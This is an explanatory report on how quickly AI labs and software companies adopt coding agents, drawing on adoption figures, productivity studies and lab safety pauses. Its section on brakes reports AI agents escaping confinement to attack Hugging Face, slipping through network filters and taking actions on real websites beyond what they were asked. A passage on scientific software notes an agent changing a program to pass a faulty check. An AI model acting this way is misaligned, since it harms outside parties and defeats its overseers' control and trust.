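Here m is the time when the share reaches 50 percent, and k sets how steep the curve is. The odds, meaning the share that has switched divided by the share that hasn't, grow by a constant factor each month. Going from 10 to 90 percent takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, so:

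months from 10% to 90% = ln(81) ÷ k ≈ 4.39 ÷ k

If Anthropic's "low single digits" means 3 percent, its odds rose from 0.031 to 4, or about 129-fold, in 15 months. That gives k = ln(129) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.32, and a rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 14 months. Google's odds rose ninefold, from 1/3 to 3, in 18 months. That gives k = ln(9) ÷ 18 ≈ 0.12, and the same rise takes about 36 months.

By these numbers, Anthropic moved more than two and a half times as fast as Google, but the result depends heavily on the dates chosen. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds a figure of around 30 percent for Google in April 2025, so the period can be split in two.

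| Company and period | Change in AI's share of code | Months | Implied months from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 to May 2026 | 3% to 80% | 15 | 14 |
| Google, October 2024 to April 2026 | 25% to 75% | 18 | 36 |
| Google, October 2024 to April 2025 | 25% to 30% | 6 | 105 |
| Google, April 2025 to April 2026 | 30% to 75% | 12 | 27 |
| Google's code completion, July 2022 to June 2024 (by characters) | 3% to 50% | 23 | 29 |

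The 105-month figure is unreliable, because a point or two of rounding would change it enormously. But Google clearly sped up after April 2025, and a single logistic curve fits its figures badly. Over roughly the period that Anthropic's numbers cover, Google's time is 27 months, about twice Anthropic's. Anthropic's time could be from 11 months, if it started at 1 percent, to 15 months, if it started at 5 percent.

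The two companies also reached similar levels at about the same time, with Google at 75 percent in April 2026 and Anthropic above 80 percent in May. Anthropic's curve is steeper because it started lower. That low start may be partly due to how the share was measured, since Anthropic's engineers were already copying snippets from chatbots before 2025, and a system that attributes code to Claude could easily miss those. The simplest explanation for the similar finish is that coding agents became good enough in 2025 to write most of the code at both companies.

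Google, like Anthropic, builds its own models and coding tools, so comparing the two companies' adoption speeds can't show how much building the tools sped up adoption at either one.

### Microsoft's home-made and bought agents

Microsoft comes closer to a test, because in early 2026 it offered its engineers two similar agents, one from its own subsidiary GitHub and one from Anthropic. Both run from the command line, where programmers type instructions to the computer. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who all work for Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of engineers from 5 January to 29 April.

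They studied uptake only for GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI, among engineers who had not used it before and had no access to Claude Code. Colleagues' use of the tool mattered most. If over a quarter of the people under an engineer's manager's manager had used Copilot CLI in the previous two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216 percent higher than if none had. That would raise a 2 percent chance of starting in a given week to about 6 percent. The odds were 82 percent higher if the engineer's own manager used it, and 54 percent higher if at least a quarter of the engineer's regular code-review partners did.

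If people copy their colleagues, a lab that builds an agent has a head start, since the agent's developers are heavy users from the beginning and everyone else works near them. But the study's results could also be due to similarity, because engineers on the same team do similar work and a tool that suits one will probably suit the rest.

Other factors predicted whether engineers kept using the new agent, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues defined as using it on at least five of their first 14 days. Engineers who had used GitHub's older Copilot on more than 60 days in the previous three months had 83 percent higher odds of trying the agent than those who had never used the older tool. They were somewhat less likely to stay with the agent, perhaps because they could go back to a tool they knew. Engineers who created at least two pull requests a week had 31 percent higher odds of staying than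 those who had created none. Years at the company made almost no difference. The paper reports relative odds but not the share of engineers who took up the agent, so it provides no adoption curve to compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

To measure output, the study looked at engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January. It used the records of engineers who never used the agents to estimate how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24 percent more than that estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and found no effect, as expected. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be noise. However, the adopters chose to start using the agents, and some may have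 done so because they had a lot of code to write that spring.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues then compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9 percent more pull requests in the weeks they used it, and those who used only Claude Code merged 11.4 percent more. Both gains may be overstated, because engineers on holiday neither use an agent nor merge pull requests. Holidays don't obviously explain why the gain with Copilot CLI was more than twice the gain with Claude Code.

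The researchers suggest that people may have used the two agents for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft better because Microsoft owns its maker. The second explanation is what we would expect if building a tool helps a company adopt it faster. This is the most direct comparison yet between an in-house agent and a bought one, but the evidence is weak. Claude Code went mostly to particular divisions, so its users worked on different products from Copilot CLI's users, and Microsoft has an interest in the result.

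Soon after the study ended, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw most of its Claude Code licences. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI*, it had opened access the previous December and invited project managers and designers, as well as developers, to try the tool. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back toward its own* reports that the change affected the division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams, where Copilot CLI, which lacked some of Claude Code's features, was less popular. Microsoft's official reason was to settle on one tool, but people familiar with the decision, cited in The Decoder's report, said that saving money before the end of the financial year was also a major reason.

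Microsoft's engineers had until 30 June to switch from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. TechRadar's *Microsoft may discontinue Claude Code internally as it looks to push users* says Anthropic's models remained available inside Copilot CLI. So even Microsoft's own agent relied partly on another company's models.

In this case, owning a tool did increase its use, because the company took away a competitor that many engineers preferred. A frontier lab could do the same to its researchers. According to Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Google has let some teams at Google DeepMind use Claude Code, which has reportedly caused friction among employees over which tools to standardise on. If a rival's agent is better for some part of AI research, a lab that insists on its own will have high uptake but benefit less than if it allowed the rival's.

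### Other reasons for the gap

Google and Microsoft also built many of their earlier tools, and those spread at very different speeds. At Google, static analysis took years to catch on, while code completion spread much faster, so building the tools in-house doesn't explain the difference. A company can also use agents heavily without building them. One firm that bought its tools reached about 90 percent AI-authored pull requests. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, is not a frontier lab, but it said in April 2026 that AI generated at least 65 percent of its new code, ten points below Google's figure that month.

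Building the tool may plausibly matter more for an AI agent than for earlier developer tools, because a lab can retrain the agent on its own staff's work, although Google's code completion also learned from its users. If retraining gives labs a large advantage, their staff should use an agent much more than equally keen customers with the same access. Nobody has published that comparison.

Size is one of several other differences between the labs and their customers that could produce the same gap. The parts of a large company start at different times, so the company as a whole looks slow even if each part moves quickly. If three equal divisions each take 14 months to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, and they start a year apart, the whole company takes about 30 months. This alone could account for most of the difference between Google and Anthropic, which has far fewer engineers. The same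 thing happened on a smaller scale inside OpenAI, where the lawyers started months after the engineers and then moved faster.

The age of a lab's code may matter less than one would expect. Anthropic dates from 2021, while Google has decades' worth of old code that is still in use and often hard to change. Yet some of Google's favourite examples involve rewriting old code. Pichai, its chief executive, said in April that agents and engineers had finished a complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. In July, he said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to do two years of work in three months. Pichai chose these examples himself, the Chrome work was unfinished, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes such claims about time as almost impossible to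 check.

People who join an AI lab are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most programmers, and would have adopted agents early wherever they worked. The ideal study would follow engineers who moved between a lab and an ordinary company, and check whether their use of agents changed. Without such a study, the OpenAI figures can't separate the effect of the workplace from the effect of its hiring. Hiring doesn't seem to explain everything, since OpenAI's lawyers worked there for months and hardly used Codex.

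Free access to the models is the advantage most closely tied to building them. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, May 2026) linked the withdrawal of Claude Code to the rising price of heavy AI use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite the top user at Meta, whose 281 billion tokens in 30 days could have cost more than $1.4 million at Anthropic's public prices. By August, OpenAI's median researcher was using $600 or more a day, which comes to at least $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, and few companies would pay that for an ordinary engineer.

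Computing isn't free for a lab that builds its own agent, because the same chips could serve customers or run experiments, but the lab pays its own costs rather than the retail price and has no licences for a finance department to cancel. These advantages matter much more for letting staff run ten agents at once than for getting them to try one, which is cheap. Building the tool is therefore more likely to affect how much work a lab's staff hand over than how soon they start. If price is the main reason labs use agents more heavily, other companies should catch up as the cost of running agents falls.

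## Whether competitive pressure speeds absorption

Fear of falling behind rivals could make a frontier lab's staff start using a tool sooner, but it may not make them better at using it. The best evidence on how pressure affects each comes from a software company that ordered its engineers to double their output.

### Rivalry and usage targets

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei predicted that the commercial race between AI companies will keep heating up, and that its intensity will make it harder for them to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the essay's estimate that "literally trillions of dollars per year" are at stake. The labs also hire from one another. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to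 self-improving superintelligence", according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*.

Such statements don't show how hard a company pushes its own staff to use AI. Usage targets are more concrete. Jacobs reports that Meta's internal documents set a goal for agents to assist with 55 percent of code changes in certain groups in the last quarter of 2025. For the first half of 2026, some teams were supposed to have 65 percent of their engineers using AI to write more than 75 percent of their committed code. A team whose engineers all write the same amount of code could meet that target with AI writing only about half of it.

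Google has tied AI use to some employees' performance reviews, including some outside engineering. Other companies have gone further. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 the online-shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools.

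People can meet a usage target without getting more done, for instance by asking an agent for code they could have written just as quickly. An output target is harder to meet that way, though people are tempted to game it in other ways.

### An order to double pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company, which He and colleagues don't name, sells customer-support software to other businesses. Its engineers could spend as much as they wanted on AI tools, so they had about as much help as any company could buy. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who had used the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code,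 and how much.

Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would be misleading, because the early users had opened far more pull requests even before they had AI. He and colleagues instead compare each developer's output before and after first using it. Developers started in different months, so in any month the researchers can subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design. In its simplest form:

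log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β × (1 if using AI that month, 0 if not)

The first term removes lasting differences between people, and the second removes anything that affected everyone in the same month, such as a holiday. β is the remaining change associated with using AI. Suppose a developer's monthly pull requests rise 30 percent, from 20 to 26, after they start using AI, while those of colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed rise 10 percent. The estimated effect is an increase of about 18 percent (1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18).

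The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025, before the order, and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after it, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. describe this as slow, although the deadline was still two months away.

Little of the increase came with the order itself. Output was about 10 percent higher after June 2025 when the researchers controlled for who was using AI, but the difference disappeared when they also controlled for how much AI each developer had used. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer first used AI, and it was higher still among developers who had accumulated more AI-written code. At April 2026 levels of use, the two effects together came to 46 percent.

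At the company, AI use was associated with 44 percent more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent more in older ones, and the 12 percent increase could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

### Whether the extra work was real

The engineers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. Pull requests whose titles indicated bug fixes or new features increased faster than pull requests in general. Developers were also active for about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But AI may have used more lines to do the same job, and nobody measured how much the new features were worth to customers.

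The company had more trouble checking the work. It was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that got a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

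The company therefore met the target partly by changing what a pull request had to go through before merging. That may have been sensible, since engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss many slower problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. An AI lab that removed human review in the same way would also risk missing mistakes in experiments, which can produce believable but false results without causing a crash.

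### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

The company didn't choose at random who would use AI or when. If keen engineers changed their habits in the same month that they took up the tools, the study would credit AI with both changes. Output was fairly flat before first use, which makes an existing upward trend unlikely, but this can't rule out a change that began in the same month. The estimate also depends on the statistical method:

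| Measure or method | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| Raw change per active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| First use plus accumulated use, at April 2026 levels | 46% |
| A single average step from using AI, allowing for changes in each month | 22% |
| A single average step, compared only with developers who had not yet used AI | 14% or 18%, depending on the method |

Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. By early 2026, few developers still hadn't used AI, and their output was rising too. The stricter methods assume that this shared rise would have happened anyway, but some of it could have come from AI, through automatic reviewers or tools missing from the logs. Of the 113 developers counted as never having used AI, 36 had written at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-made. He and colleagues estimate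 that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, and they can't narrow that range further with their data.

The effect of the order is even less certain than the effect of AI. Everyone received the order on the same date, and the logs for Claude Code begin only a month later. Most developers started using Claude Code in the wave that followed. The researchers think the order set off that wave, but a good new tool might have spread just as quickly without it. Finding out would require comparing similar companies with and without such an order.

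### Whether pressure can shorten the learning

The data only partly support the natural reading of these results, which is that pressure can shorten the wait before first use but not the time people need to learn. The amount of AI-written code predicted a developer's output better than months since first use did. The average gain was 32 percent after three months, 27 percent after six and 41 percent after nine, so it did not rise steadily with experience. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before from the first month onwards, and light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may use AI heavily because they have more to do, so these figures can't show that heavy use would help everyone as much.

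If practice matters more than elapsed time, a lab could learn much faster than this company did. The company's average developer used $856 worth of Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. By August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $856 of computing every two days. But the extra practice might not help much, because in the study's main formula, ten times as much accumulated AI code is associated with only about 6 percent more pull requests. A version that uses the square root of the amount fits the data slightly better and implies more benefit at high levels of use.

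Pressure can also leave less time for practice. Miller et al., cited in He et al., describe a "productivity pressure paradox" in which managers raise expectations without giving people time to build the skills they need. An engineer with a monthly quota may stick to familiar methods instead of spending a week learning to run several agents.

Some of the ten months may have been spent waiting for better models. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-made climbed towards 90 percent, rising fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. He and colleagues tested whether AI users gained more than non-users after each new model and found no clear difference. But so few non-users were left that the test could easily have missed one, and it couldn't detect a benefit that reached everybody at once. Frontier labs make their own models, so rivalry might speed absorption there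 by improving the tool sooner, even if it doesn't make users more skilled.

Competitive pressure can hardly increase the number of users at a lab like OpenAI, where nearly all employees already use Codex. It could still lead them to give Codex more of their work. The software company's experience suggests that giving it more work would produce more code fairly soon, but that a person or another AI system would then have to check that code.

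### Brakes that ordinary tools never met

Earlier developer tools could fail a security review, but companies never had to suspend Git for breaking into another organization's servers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then had to decide, one workload at a time, what could safely resume.

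A second problem followed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, its next model, had critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at the "Critical" level during development, even if the company has no plan to release it. The rules therefore restricted the lab's own researchers first, whereas most software has to meet its strictest requirements when it reaches customers.

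OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

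On 20 September, an agent in training got through a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from that day until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also stopped running its newest models with tools, but ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers continued as normal. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run in which the escape happened and begin a new one with more safeguards.

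OpenAI announced the training halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. One agent had found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

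On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Tests that need the live web must therefore wait or run on a copy, which may be a poor substitute.

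So far, these slowdowns look small beside the speed-ups that optimists describe. The two training pauses at OpenAI add up to about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year, and they didn't stop all research. Continuous monitoring may slow research more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the model use it covers, so a fixed number of chips can do about 17 percent less of that work. In the formula that Kwa borrows from Greenblatt, losing 17 percent of all computing power would slow research by about 8 percent. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because monitoring applies to only part of the computing.

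However, safety restrictions tighten as models improve, whereas people usually come to trust an ordinary tool as it improves and check it less closely. OpenAI's strictest rules took effect because Astra was more capable than earlier models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If each new model needs a longer investigation than the last, these restrictions could offset some of the acceleration that Cotra expects.

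### Whether rivalry erodes the brakes

On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly said they agreed. AFP reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

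*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a statement that OpenAI published on 30 November, says the company described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, writes that at a staff meeting in September Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause with rival labs, but that agreement may be difficult. President Trump also offered little help. He agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers, but then said the US would not be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead.

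The labs also control most of the checks that could slow them down. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, under the oversight of a board committee. Those leaders feel the competition most directly. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on superintelligence in the 30 November statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but also credit competition with driving progress.

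Still, OpenAI stopped twice in three months without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Commercial interests may even favour some restraint, since another escape could drive away customers or prompt regulators to intervene. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports his view that focusing on safety will have a cost but will be worth it to maintain confidence in US companies.

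It is too early to tell which influence is stronger. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled came out on 5 November (AP, 2026), less than two months after Amodei's appeal. It mostly covers the period before the appeal, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic then slowed down. OpenAI's training pauses followed embarrassing incidents, lasted two weeks or less and left its products on sale. OpenAI would lose far more by keeping its best research assistant switched off for several months, with no recent incident to justify it, while a competitor used one just as good.

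## Whether agents adapt to a codebase or people adapt to agents

Optimists also argue that a coding agent can adapt to a company's code, whereas with earlier tools people had to do the adapting. Before Microsoft moved Windows to Git, for example, it considered splitting up 20 years of code to suit the tool. If the optimists are right, labs should benefit from a new assistant sooner, and people would need less of the understanding that Narayanan considers essential.

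### How an agent finds its way around

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex works through a task. The harness (the software around the model) sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, one of which runs commands on the user's computer. The model returns either a final answer or a command. The harness runs any command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model gives its final answer.

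Suppose an engineer reports that training runs crash when they restart from a saved copy. The agent might search the code for the word "resume", open the three files that contain it, and follow a function call into a fourth. It runs that file's test, reads the error, changes a line and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the new error helps narrow down the cause. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even an unsuccessful repair can guide the next attempt.

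Claude Code searches in much the same way, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026). Some other AI tools look up passages in an index of the code, but the index can be weeks out of date and return a function that the team has since renamed. An agent that reads the live files avoids this problem, but it needs some idea of where to look. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a vague search through a billion lines would reach that limit before the work began. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may lose details.

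The model itself doesn't change as the agent works on a codebase. What the agent learns stays in the conversation, and a new session starts again from the files. Programmers therefore keep instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, for the agent to read at the start of each session. A sample in *Skill Issue* (2026) gives instructions that would suit a new employee equally well: read the project's documentation, find everything that calls a public function before changing it, and try a few fast tests before running them all.

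### Evidence that agents adapt

Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code succeeds on open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. In May 2026 it succeeded in 76 percent of these sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a separate Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

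That is a large improvement, but the measure has weaknesses. A session doesn't show whether the code broke a month later. If engineers trusted the agent more, they would check and correct its work less, which would raise the score even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic also notes that shifts in what people ask for can change the rate in the short term. The figures also don't separate better knowledge of Anthropic's code from better programming in general.

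The case of the crashing training jobs shows more directly how an agent can learn an unfamiliar system. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs to find the cause, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The problem suited an agent well because a job either crashes or doesn't, so every attempt produced useful information.

Old scientific software is often harder to work with because small academic teams wrote much of it for a single paper, with few tests and little documentation. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, July 2026) describes eight projects, mostly in biology, that used agents to modernise, speed up or replace such software. According to OpenAI's summary, which has the same title, five projects used Codex alone and three combined it with Claude Code.

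Two of the projects were migrations of the kind that programmers used to do by hand. One replaced the build system of cyvcf2, a library for reading genetic data, because the library had become hard to install and release after a decade of changes in the software around it. The other moved MHCflurry, a program that predicts which protein fragments the immune system will detect, from one machine-learning framework to another, which changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. MHCflurry's previously released models still worked, and their predictions matched the old ones within small tolerances. Code still has to be rewritten to suit new tools, but agents can do much of the rewriting.

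The agents were much worse at judging when the work was finished. One project rewrote STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that matches RNA sequences to a genome. People had to trace individual sequences through both programs to get the new version to agree with the old one more than 90 percent of the time. Agreement eventually passed 99.8 percent on a test of 10,000 yeast sequences. In another project, an error in a check led the agent to change the program instead of the check.

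In seven of the eight projects, people put most of their effort into designing checks and interpreting the results. The exception was a set of small edits that cut a DNA simulator's running time by 31 percent. The agent could compare the new output with the old byte by byte, so it needed essentially no help after the first prompt.

These are selected successes. The contributors described projects they had already finished, and Li and colleagues did not reproduce all the results. Three of the authors work at OpenAI, including the one who ran the simulator project. The report is good evidence that agents can adapt to old and awkward code, but it can't show how often they fail.

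### What experienced developers already knew

In early 2025, AI tools did badly on projects that their users knew well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged over 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The outcome was:

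change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

After adjusting for task difficulty, the researchers estimated that developers took 19 percent longer with AI, so a job that would have taken an hour without it took about 71 minutes. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Three were about the codebase: the developers knew it very well, it was large and complex, and the AI didn't use the unwritten knowledge that mattered there. The other two were the AI's unreliable output and the developers' excessive optimism about it, which may have led them to use AI where it didn't help. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best, although the trial was too small to establish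 this firmly.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and Becker and colleagues had themselves warned that better models might soon reverse the slowdown. In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
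|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of them, in the later study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

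METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the new data suggest newer models speed developers up materially, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current agents. It is still a reminder that an agent's value depends on what the person already knows. Someone who has worked on a project for five years can often go straight to the right line, while the agent has to search for it.

### The work people still do for agents

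In August 2025, an OpenAI team began an experiment in which Codex wrote all the code, starting from an empty repository. It produced about a million lines in five months. Lopopolo (2026) estimates in *Harness engineering* that this took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Progress was slower than expected at first, because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed.

The engineers' main job became supplying what Codex lacked. They tried putting all their guidance into one large instruction file, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. A guide of about 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents worked better. Decisions made in chat threads also had to go into the repository, because Codex couldn't access them elsewhere. The team also made it possible for Codex to start its own copy of the product for each change and read the logs.

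Codex wrote the instruction files, checks and tools, but people had to notice that it needed them. People also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they turned their standards into rules that other agents could apply. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this preparation and may not carry over to projects without it.

Anthropic has seen similar preparation among the customers whose rollouts spread fastest. A small team, or sometimes one person, set up the tools before most programmers got access. These teams write instructions for each part of the codebase, specify which tests to run there, and connect Claude to internal documents. Anthropic recommends reviewing the setup every three to six months, because a rule that helped an older model can hinder a newer one. Anthropic has also taken over some of this work. Scripts that helped Claude Code handle Perforce, another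 version control system, became redundant once Anthropic added support for it.

OpenAI's own staff do far more than its customers to connect agents to their work. A plugin can combine reusable instructions with access to a company's data and tools. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that 95 percent of active users at OpenAI use plugins each week, compared with 9 percent at typical business customers and 21 percent at the tenth of customers that generate the most AI output per user. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) suggests that access to AI may not be enough without investment in training, shared ways of working and data infrastructure.

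The 95 percent figure shows that people at a frontier lab still rely on this kind of setup, even though they know the models well. It is weak evidence about how much work the setup takes, because using a plugin may only mean installing one that a colleague built, and OpenAI doesn't report how long people spend building them.

### Whether the instructions help

People put a lot of effort into instruction files. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files in 1,925 repositories, which found that developers keep making small additions to them. But the evidence that the files improve an agent's work is weak.

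*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects. Success rates rose by an average of 2.4 percent with instruction files written by the developers and fell by 2 percent with files written by an AI, but either change could be chance. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more and raised costs by over 20 percent.

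*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which Claude Code passed 53 percent of attempts without an instruction file and 56 percent with one. Codex passed 59 percent without a file and 57 percent with one. The experiment had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would have missed even a 30-point improvement about four times in ten.

Khatri also looked at attempts that nearly succeeded and found that the agents generally hadn't lacked information about the project. In one case, the program needed to renew a login before it expired, but the agent made it wait for a failure and then retry. Instructions did seem to save time in a project whose full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. After a warning about this, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 24 percent sooner, but that figure comes from only five tasks.

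These experiments favour the optimists. If removing the instructions makes little difference, agents must be finding most of what they need in the code. But both experiments counted a task as solved if the tests passed. A reviewer might still reject code that ignored the project's conventions, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend instruction files for practices that an agent wouldn't expect. The projects were also public and had files good enough to learn from, whereas a lab's code may depend more on decisions that nobody wrote down.

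### Less to learn, more to check

People still have to adapt to agents, but less than they did to earlier tools. They spend less time searching through code, learning commands and rewriting old programs by hand, and a few people can do most of the remaining setup for everyone. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 engineers each need three days to learn a new build system, that takes 3,000 working days. If four people spend three months preparing the codebase for agents, that takes about 250 working days, and all 1,000 engineers benefit.

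This differs from earlier rollouts and should shorten the time between getting a new assistant and using it well. The difference matters less for tools like Copilot, which required little adaptation.

Checking is harder to share, because each new result needs its own check. In the scientific projects, someone still had to know which differences mattered to a biologist. So Narayanan's claim that people must answer for the result holds up better than the claim that they must first spend a long time learning the code. Agents can write many of the tests, but if an agent misunderstands the goal, its tests may contain the same mistake.

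### Whether research code is easier

AI research code is often new, and researchers frequently rewrite it. That should help agents, because such code has fewer old conventions and people have had little time to gain experience with it. The software company that ordered its engineers to double their output also saw larger gains in its newer repositories.

Anthropic runs a small test of this kind of work, in which it gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that these are not real-world training speed-ups, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The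 test also gives Claude a clear target, which much research code lacks.

METR's second study found no sign that AI tools help more with younger code. Its new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, but their measured gain was smaller than the original developers'. This is weak evidence against the idea that the code's age was the main obstacle, because the confidence intervals overlap and the groups differed in other ways. A frontier lab also has shared data and training systems that many people depend on, and changing those may be more like changing an old product.

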